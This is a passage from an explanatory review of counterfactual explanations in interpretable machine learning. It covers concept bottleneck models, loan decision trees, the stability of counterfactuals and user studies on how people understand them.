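The evidence is weaker for counterfactuals. Similar weights show that two models rely on similar concepts, but not whether changing a concept would change the decision. When 500 other numbers also influence the decision, the answer can depend on them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete, whether or not it leaks. That is true of explaining the correct answer, but if the class predictor receives only rounded concepts, those concepts determine the model's decision. A counterfactual about them can then be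 exact even when the model is wrong. Restricting the predictor in this way makes explanations of this step complete rather than partial, but makes the model less accurate.

One of his own experiments also shows that a successful correction may prove little. He trained an ordinary network without rewarding it for predicting concepts, but corrected 22 of its neurons during training as if they represented concepts. Its accuracy then improved when he set those neurons to the concepts' true values. Without correction, the neurons matched their concepts only moderately well, averaging 81 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A model can thus respond sensibly when someone sets a neuron to "yellow" even if that neuron doesn't reliably mean "yellow" at other times.

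### Harm from correcting only some concepts

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) proves that the two conditions for benign leakage are not enough. Even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, correcting a concept can increase the model's error by any amount. The increase has no upper limit partly because the theorem uses squared error, which is itself unbounded.

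Suppose an encoder fails to recognise bananas as yellow under blue light, but the residual records the light. The class predictor can learn that "not yellow, under blue light" means a banana. Suppose also that the encoder recognises lemons as yellow in any light, so "yellow, under blue light" has always meant a lemon. If someone corrects the label to "yellow" for a banana under blue light, the predictor changes its correct answer, banana, to lemon, because it had learned to work with the encoder's mistakes.

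Verghese and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs. They made 80 different sets of 50 concepts and trained three models on each. For every model, they corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. The table gives averages. Harm means an increase in the model's loss, a measure of its error, compared with leaving the concepts uncorrected.

| Training | Harm after all corrections | Worst harm along the way | Orders with a harmful stage |
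|---|---|---|---|
| Espinosa Zarlenga's term | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| The same, plus a penalty for harmful single corrections | Not compared here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

With neither addition, correcting all the concepts increased the loss by 0.0198. Espinosa Zarlenga's term therefore solved the problem he designed it for, but in more than nine in ten orders of correction, the loss was still higher at some stage than with no correction. The new penalty reduced this with little effect on accuracy, which was about 78% for all three types of model. Harmful stages were common but usually mild, since any increase in loss counts, however small. Harm was greater when the concepts left out more of the information needed to identify the species.

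Counterfactuals normally change only one or two concepts, so they also create partly edited states. Verghese and colleagues suggest that these states cause problems because the combination of concepts and residual is unlike anything in the training data. This can happen even with a complete set of concepts, if a program edits one concept and leaves related ones alone. But the experiment doesn't measure how often counterfactuals are false, because it edits concepts to match an unchanged photograph more closely, while a counterfactual makes them match it less. Finding out what the model would do if the concepts really were different requires changing the photograph itself.

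### Editing the concept or editing the input

A concept edit changes a value inside the model, such as the truth degree of "yellow", and recalculates only what comes after it. An input edit changes the fruit in the photograph and runs the whole model again. The conclusion of the four-premise argument is about a fruit that isn't yellow, so it predicts the result of an input edit, but a program that inverts literals makes only a concept edit.

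When a decision tree uses recorded features, changing a feature in a counterfactual is the same as editing the input. The tree's rules are fixed, so if the counterfactual changes the income field, the tree will treat the altered application exactly as predicted. But an applicant who really earned more might also pay off some debt, and the tree would then receive a different application from the one in the counterfactual.

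When the rules come from a surrogate, testing a counterfactual means running the edited input through the black box, which doesn't involve the surrogate. A local surrogate's rule may also change with the input, because a new surrogate fitted near the edited input may produce different conditions.

In concept models, the two edits can have different effects. The encoder may not detect the change, or it may also change related concepts. It may produce a different truth degree from the one the program selected, as with the fire alarm's 0.4. DCR and CMR may also apply a different rule.

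A direct test would compare the two edits on many inputs:

1. Choose a concept that the applied rule uses, invert it inside the model, and record the new class.
2. Make a version of the input that lacks the property but is otherwise the same.
3. Run the whole model on it, and record the class, the concepts and the applied rule.
4. Calculate how often the two edits give the same class.

When the classes differ, the recorded concepts and rule help to show why. If "yellow" still has a high truth degree for the altered photograph, the encoder relied on something other than the colour. If the concepts are as expected but the rule has changed, the difference comes from the rule.

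It is difficult to change one property of an image and nothing else. Artificial images such as those in dSprites are a good place to start, because the program that draws them can change a shape while keeping its size and position. With photographs, an image generator might alter other details, so the test would need a control in which the generator redraws each image without removing the property. If the model often changes its decision about the redrawn images too, the edited ones are not reliable evidence.

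No study appears to have run this comparison on DCR, CMR or similar models. The closest work, *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), covers only one side of it. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to recognise pain and emotions from facial muscle movements, and supplied a graph of which movements matter for which emotion. Training required that setting a movement's truth degree to 0 change the scores of the emotions linked to it and leave the other scores unchanged.

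Training brought the movements the model relied on closer to those specified by the supplied rules. For pain, where a standard formula specifies the relevant movements, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.57. For seven emotions, agreement with the supplied graph rose from 0.50 to 0.84. But the model scored only 0.24, no better than a control model, on whether the movements it relied on were present in the face. That score rose to 0.59 when the researchers replaced the graph they had learned from data with an established one. A model can therefore respond to concept edits as intended and still give a poor account of the actual face. Huynh and colleagues did not edit the faces. They mention EDCT, a method that edits images to check explanations from models that answer questions about pictures, but EDCT has no concept edit to compare with the image edit.

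Some models try to make a concept edit behave more like an input edit. In Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, the model learns how the concepts and the residual vary together. When a user changes the concepts from their predicted logits *μ*₍c₎ to new ones *z*₍c₎, the expected residual moves from *μ*₍r₎ to

$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c - \mu_c)$$

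Σ₍cc₎ describes how the concepts vary with each other, and Σ₍rc₎ how the residual varies with the concepts. If there is only one concept, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with the residual, lowering its logit by 4 lowers the expected residual by 2.4. To mark a concept as absent without using an extreme value, Marcou and colleagues use the 5th percentile of the probabilities that the encoder gave it in training, so the rest of the model receives a value within the range it received in training.

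Both steps should bring the edited state closer to one that a real image would produce. But the model has learned only what usually goes together, so it can't show how this particular fruit would have looked in another colour. Marcou and colleagues also tested it by correcting concepts, not by altering images.

### What equivalent models have in common

Suppose a model passes every test so far. Its nearest counterfactuals still can't reveal how it reached a decision, because they depend only on which inputs get which class. The earlier loan tree asks about income first. Here is another tree:

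1. Is debt at most 15? If so, approve if income is above 40, and otherwise reject.
2. If not, approve if income is above 70, and otherwise reject.

The two trees make the same decision for every applicant, but they take different steps for the applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 20. The original tree checks only whether income is above 40 and rejects the application. The new tree checks the debt first, then whether income is above 70.

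The nearest counterfactual is the same for both, an income just over 40 with a debt of 15. It must be, because the closest input *x′* with the wanted class depends only on the distance and the function from inputs to classes. If several inputs tie, the set of tied answers is the same. The three-tree forest from the section on exact search makes the same decisions, so it has the same counterfactuals, as would a neural network or a printed table with the same decisions. Abductive, contrastive and conjunctive explanations can't distinguish these models either, because their definitions also refer only to the function.

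Whether this matters depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means how the decision depends on the input, the two trees have the same reasoning, and the counterfactual leaves nothing out in this respect. Wachter and colleagues had this kind of dependence in mind. If it means the steps of the calculation, the counterfactual can't show them.

An auditor might care about the steps a program takes to reach a decision. Consider a tree that first splits on the applicant's sex and then applies the same tests on both branches. Sex never affects the decision, so no nearest counterfactual will change it, but the program has still read a field that the bank may have promised not to use. Anyone who reads the tree can see this. The applied rule is therefore better evidence about the steps than a counterfactual derived from it, even though the rule may contain conditions that made no difference to the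 decision.

### Counterfactuals ordered by relevance

DCR's procedure inverts concepts in order of relevance, and relevance is a number inside the model. Its counterfactuals can therefore differ between models that make the same decisions. Suppose models A and B agree on every photograph, and both predict "banana" if its score is at least 0.5. For one fruit, both generate the rule "not round and yellow", with different relevances:

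| | Relevance of "round" | Relevance of "yellow" | First inversion | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.3 | Round | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.9 | Yellow | 0.1 |

If both literals are fully true of the fruit, each model gives it a score of 1, whatever their relevances. The first inversion changes the decision in both models. Model A's explanation is "if it had been round", and model B's is "if it had not been yellow". Each explanation matches its model's arithmetic. In model A, removing "yellow" alone would leave the score at 0.7 and the decision unchanged.

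So the argument from equivalent models doesn't apply to these counterfactuals, but what they reveal may never affect a prediction. The two models make the same prediction for every real photograph, including photographs of round fruit and fruit that isn't yellow, because they generate new rules for those photographs. The difference in relevance appears only when someone edits a concept and keeps the old rule.

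Inverting concepts in order of relevance can also make the explanation longer than necessary. Suppose a rule contains concepts P, Q and R, in descending order of relevance. Inverting R alone would change the class, and so would inverting P and Q together, but inverting only P or only Q would not. The procedure inverts P, then Q, and stops with two changes where one would do. Checking afterwards whether any change can be undone doesn't help, since restoring either P or Q brings back the original class.

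A program could instead find all the smallest sets of changes and use relevance only to choose among them if there is more than one. The explanation would then be as short as possible, but in this example the program would return R, the least relevant of the three concepts.

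## What people may infer from a rule-guided counterfactual

Suppose the bank rejects the applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 20, and tells them that its loan tree would have approved an income of 72. The applicant could draw three conclusions:

- The tree would have approved the same application with an income of 72.
- If the applicant raises their income to 72 and applies again, the bank will approve the loan.
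- With an income of 72, the applicant would be more likely to repay the loan.

Only the conclusion about the tree's decision concerns the model alone. The success of a new application also depends on what else has changed by then. The tree's rules cannot show whether the applicant will repay, because that depends on the applicant's finances.

A change can lead a model to predict a better outcome without making that outcome any more likely. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to tell from photographs of celebrities whether a person is young. They took people without grey hair whom the network classified as young, and generated a copy of each photograph with grey hair. The prediction changed to "old" in about 32% of cases, although the poor quality of the grey-haired images may have contributed. "With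 grey hair, the model would have classified you as old" is therefore true of many people. Age causes grey hair, so the network can use grey hair as evidence of age, but dyeing someone's hair grey would not make them older.

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) trained a decision tree on German credit data. For one rejected loan applicant, the counterfactual was to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. If savers repay more often because they are careful with money, someone who moves 100 marks they already have into an account will meet the tree's criteria for approval without becoming more likely to repay.

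### Why following the advice can fail

Even an applicant who cares only about the bank's decision can't rely on the counterfactual, because people rarely change one feature at a time. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, who learns that she would have got a loan if she had $14,000 in the account. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save the extra $5,000 a year. After two years she has the $14,000, but her age and income now differ from those in the counterfactual. A conjunctive counterfactual explanation would show her if either had to stay the same.

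Related concepts cause the same problem. Suppose a model guesses a man's age from a photograph with this rule list:

1. Beard but no moustache: under 40.
2. Otherwise, grey hair: over 40.
3. Otherwise: under 40.

For a grey-haired man with a beard and a moustache, the list predicts "over 40". Without the moustache, line 1 would apply and it would predict "under 40". This counterfactual is valid and changes only one concept. But few men wear a beard without a moustache, and a man who shaves off his moustache usually shaves off his beard too. Line 2 would then apply, and the model would still predict "over 40".

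Some features are beyond anyone's control. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, built a program that explains the behaviour of smart homes and offices, where devices follow rules that people have written. It sorts possible changes into those the user can make directly, those the user can bring about through another rule, and those nobody can make, such as a change in the weather. It generally discards the last kind. The changes that remain may still be useless. In the paper's example, Alice enters her living room, where she wants to sit in the dark, and finds the lamp on. Four rules control the lamp:

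| Condition | Action | Priority | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is sunny | Off | 1 | No |
| The sun has set | On | 2 | Yes |
| The room is empty | Off | 3 | No |
| It is after 5 p.m. | On | 4 | Yes |

Alice can't change the time or the weather, so the program tells her that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. This doesn't help someone who wants to be in the room, and it also appears to be false. When several rules apply, the system carries out the one with the highest priority. The rule for an empty room has priority 3, so one of the two rules that turn the lamp on outranks it, whether larger or smaller numbers mean higher priority. Both of those rules would still apply in an empty room, so the lamp would stay on. Running the rules on the altered situation would have revealed the mistake.

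The bank may also replace its model before the applicant returns. If a new version of the loan tree requires an income above 75 instead of 70, an applicant who followed the explanation and reached an income of 72 will be refused. Aiming for a higher income helps only if the threshold rises by less than the applicant's margin above the old one. The bank could promise to honour the counterfactual for a year, but that promise would not follow from the tree.

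Applicants who follow the advice can give the bank a reason to replace the model. If many people opened savings accounts just to get a loan, having savings would predict repayment less well. A bank that retrained its tree on their records might drop the savings condition or raise the required amount.

### Letting one change lead to others

Inverting a concept in a rule leaves all the other concepts as they were. With a causal model of the concepts, a program can also change whatever the inverted concept affects. In such a model, arrows run from causes to effects, and a formula calculates each concept from its direct causes and a background factor, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The program answers a counterfactual question in four steps:

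1. Work out from the person's actual concepts what the background factors could have been.
2. Set the chosen concept to its new value, whatever its own causes are.
3. Recalculate the concepts that it affects, using the same background factors.
4. Run the classifier on the result.

The background factors are usually uncertain, so the answer is a probability. Bjøru and colleagues use this method to explain image classifiers, which need a whole photograph as input. Their program generates an image for each possible combination *e* of the affected concepts, then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that get the new class:

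$$P(\text{new class}) = \sum_{e} P(e)\,\big[h(x_e) = \text{new class}\big]$$

Here *P*(*e*) is the probability of the combination after the change, given the person's actual concepts. The classifier is *h*, the generated image is *x*ₑ, and the square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

One of their examples is a photograph of a young woman whom the classifier correctly considers young. They ask whether it would have considered her old if she had been old. In their causal model, age affects grey hair and glasses, so there are four images to classify:

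| Generated image | Classifier's prediction |
|---|---|
| Older | Young |
| Older, with grey hair | Old |
| Older, with glasses | Old |
| Older, with grey hair and glasses | Old |

If the program treats the concepts as independent, it considers only the image without grey hair or glasses, and the probability of "old" is 0. With the causal model, it is 0.121, which is the probability that an older version of this woman would have had grey hair, glasses or both. The causal model therefore changes the answer from "no" to "probably not", and in either case the classifier would probably have misclassified her.

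The causal model made little difference across all the people correctly classified as young. The average probability was 0.972 with it and 0.966 without it. The causal model mattered more for a second classifier, which predicted attractiveness. For young women without makeup who were classified as unattractive, adding makeup changed the prediction with a probability of 0.410 in the causal model and 0.353 when the concepts were treated as independent. The causal model's figure is higher because makeup also affects whether the nose looks pointed and the eyebrows arched.

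These figures depend on the arrows being correct. Bjøru and colleagues found correlations in the data and asked a large language model which way the causation most likely ran. They also made age and gender independent, although the two are correlated in the dataset. To see how much the choice of formulas mattered, they calculated the range of answers from all formulas compatible with the data and the arrows. For the young woman, the range was 0.121 to 0.138. It doesn't account for arrows that may be missing or reversed. The image generator adds another uncertainty, because it can make a person look slightly younger or older when it is supposed to change something else. For someone close to the boundary, this alone could change the prediction.

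With a rule list that uses recorded features, the program needs no image generator, because it can run the list directly on the recalculated features. But a causal model doesn't necessarily keep correlated features together. Beards and moustaches go together mainly because both depend on whether a man shaves, not because one causes the other. So if the program removes the moustache, the beard stays, just as it does when a program inverts one literal. To remove both, the causal model has to include shaving, and the program has to change shaving instead of the moustache. A generator that has learned which concepts usually occur together would probably remove both, but only because the result is a more typical face.

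### What people assume about nearby cases

Günther and colleagues argue that someone who receives a counterfactual example assumes three properties that the example alone doesn't establish:

- Monotonicity: going further in the suggested direction also works. If $14,000 in the account is enough, so is $20,000.
- Stability of the counterfactual: small changes in other features don't undo the new decision.
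- Stability around the input: the same change also works for people with similar applications.

Let the model approve an input *x* if its score *f*(*x*) is at least *t*. A counterfactual *x′* is stable if it lies inside a box, with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for each feature, where the model approves everything:

$$f(x) \ge t \quad \text{for all } x \text{ with } l < x < u$$

It is stable around the original input *x*₀ if there is a box around *x*₀ where the model rejects everyone but would approve them after the same change:

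$$f(x) < t \le f\big(x + (x'-x_0)\big) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ with } l < x < u$$

Models with complicated boundaries between their classes can lack all three properties. Günther and colleagues give the example of a 20-tree random forest trained to predict high or low income. One of its counterfactuals involves working more hours, but working even more hours changes the prediction back to low. Small changes to the counterfactual or to the original input can also make the advice fail. The person who receives the advice cannot tell whether the model has these properties.

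The paper also proves that a counterfactual without either kind of stability is uninformative. Learning a counterfactual rules out some of the continuous scoring functions that the bank might be using, given its decision about the applicant. The counterfactual counts as informative only if the remaining functions are less able than the original set to match random labels at randomly drawn inputs. A single point doesn't reduce this ability, because a continuous function can pass through that point and still take any values at the drawn inputs. Knowing that the model is monotone in one feature from that point onwards doesn't reduce it either, because this fixes the decision only along a line, where randomly drawn inputs almost never fall. A box does reduce it, because some of the inputs can fall inside the box.

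This proof assumes that the bank could be using any continuous function. Someone who knows that the bank uses a short rule list can exclude far more possibilities, so they can learn more about other applications from a single counterfactual.

### Whether short rule lists have these properties

When each condition in a rule list or tree tests a single feature, any counterfactual inside one of the resulting boxes is stable, and a program can calculate how far each feature can move. In the loan tree, the counterfactual with an income of 72 and a debt of 20 stays valid at any income above 70. It is also stable around the input, since a raise of 34 would get anyone who now earns between 36 and 40 approved. But someone with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 would reach only 64 and be refused.

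The nearest counterfactual is the least stable because it lies at the edge of its box. For this applicant, it was an income just over 40 with a debt of 15. If the debt were 15.1, the tree would reject the application, so no box around this counterfactual meets the definition. A safety margin, such as an income of 42 and a debt of 14, restores stability but requires a larger change, so closeness and stability conflict even in a tree with four leaves.

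A short list need not be monotone. For example, a lender might offer a subsidised loan to people on middle incomes:

1. Income above 80: reject.
2. Otherwise, income above 40: approve.
3. Otherwise: reject.

An applicant who earns 38 could learn that 45 would have been enough, raise their earnings to 85, and be refused. Algorithms also learn rules with such upper limits from data. The census list in the first section predicts a high income for certain people if their capital losses are between 1,882 and 1,978. For a married person with no degree and no capital gains, the prediction is "high" with losses of 1,900, but "low" with losses of 1,800 or 2,000.

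A program can check every combination of conditions when the list is short. The loan tree has three income ranges and two debt ranges, so there are six combinations, and trying them all confirms that a higher income or a lower debt never turns an approval into a rejection. This check isn't possible with the rule that the Deep Concept Reasoner generates for one input, because a nearby input may get a different rule.

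### Stating the limits on a card

Günther and colleagues propose that banks put this information on an "explanation card" and give it to the applicant with the counterfactual. According to the card for the applicant who needed 100 marks in savings, the advice holds as long as the savings are above that amount and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans don't affect the advice, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old. Günther and colleagues suggest that such cards could help organisations explain decisions to the people affected, as the European Union's AI Act requires for many high-risk systems.

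The method for calculating the limits depends on explicit rules. The program finds the decision tree leaf that contains the counterfactual and uses the conditions on the path to it as the limits. To find the similar applicants, it shifts that leaf's box back by the suggested change and keeps the part that overlaps the original applicant's leaf.

These limits guarantee that the advice works inside the leaf, but they don't show that it fails outside. A leaf's path can include redundant conditions. For an income of 72 and a debt of 20, a card based on the loan tree would read "valid as long as your debt stays above 15", although debt makes no difference at that income. Another card in the paper recommends a master's degree and a 32-hour week, and limits its guarantee to people whose education doesn't go beyond a master's. A reader could conclude that a doctorate would lower the predicted income.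 That may be true of this tree, but a doctorate may instead lead to another leaf with the same prediction. Before printing a limit, the program should check the decisions on the other side of it.

Günther and colleagues argue from examples that people assume stability and monotonicity, and they leave testing this to future studies. They also haven't tested whether the cards prevent mistakes.

### What people do with rules and counterfactuals

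People who are given the rules may still find it hard to work out the counterfactuals themselves. For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions. Participants saw sets of rules about which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote these rules by hand to resemble learned ones. Under one rule, for instance, dairy or vegetables suited an alien that was calm, or that was grumpy on a rainy day.

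Participants had to choose a suitable recommendation, check one the researchers supplied, or decide whether a recommendation's suitability would change if one fact about the alien were different. In all six experiments, they did worse on this counterfactual question than on choosing a recommendation. The odds of a correct answer were 31% to 82% lower. Correct answers also took about 9 to 21 seconds longer, and participants rated the counterfactual questions as harder.

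In the experiments, each additional concept that the rules introduced slowed participants by about six seconds, while an additional line added only about one second. Participants were faster when the rules spelled out a concept's conditions each time than when the rules defined a name for it and then used the name. A rule such as "ripe and soft" may therefore be shorter than its full definition but no easier to use.

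*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of recommendations for groups, found the same difficulty. Participants took about 112 to 114 seconds to answer a counterfactual question and 48 to 59 seconds to predict what the system would recommend, and they were less accurate on the counterfactual questions. The researchers suggest that a counterfactual question requires several predictions in a row. Explanations in words or graphs made almost no difference to the time. Both studies measured understanding directly, because the questions had correct answers. Their results support having a program compute the counterfactual, but neither study tested what people conclude when they receive one.

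People can also explore counterfactuals by changing a model's concepts and seeing the new prediction. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people. In one experiment, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they identified two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items with one of four levels of help. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", and combined them by adding up weights instead of applying rules. The researchers selected the items so that the model classified eight of every ten correctly.

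| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them. For the sparrows, only the versions with concepts were significantly better than no help, but not significantly better than the predicted class alone. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding these people raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the predicted class alone. People who chose to experiment with the model may have been more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding the same kind of participant made no such difference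 for the emails.

The participants mostly used the changes to correct the model. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. They were therefore asking what the model would predict for the bird in the picture, and seldom for a different bird. The experiment measured how often people reached the right answer with the model's help, which is valuable, but it did not measure whether they understood what would change the model's prediction.

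Trapp and colleagues compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, but they measured only which kind people preferred. They showed 17 people, recruited through personal contacts, six scenes in which a smart home or office did something unexpected. In one scene, a speaker was playing. The causal explanation was that no meeting was going on and the social room was not empty. The counterfactual was that the speaker would have been off if there had been a meeting. Participants ranked the two explanations and the option of having no explanation.

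Participants preferred causal explanations when they were short of time, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation suggested something they could do, so neither type was the clear favourite. On a five-point scale, they rated the wording of the causal explanations 4.24 and that of the counterfactuals 2.94, but rated the content almost equally, at 3.53 and 3.65. The researchers had told them that every explanation was correct, and never asked them to predict what the speaker would do next. A participant could therefore have liked the counterfactual about the meeting without realising that emptying the social room might also have turned the speaker off.
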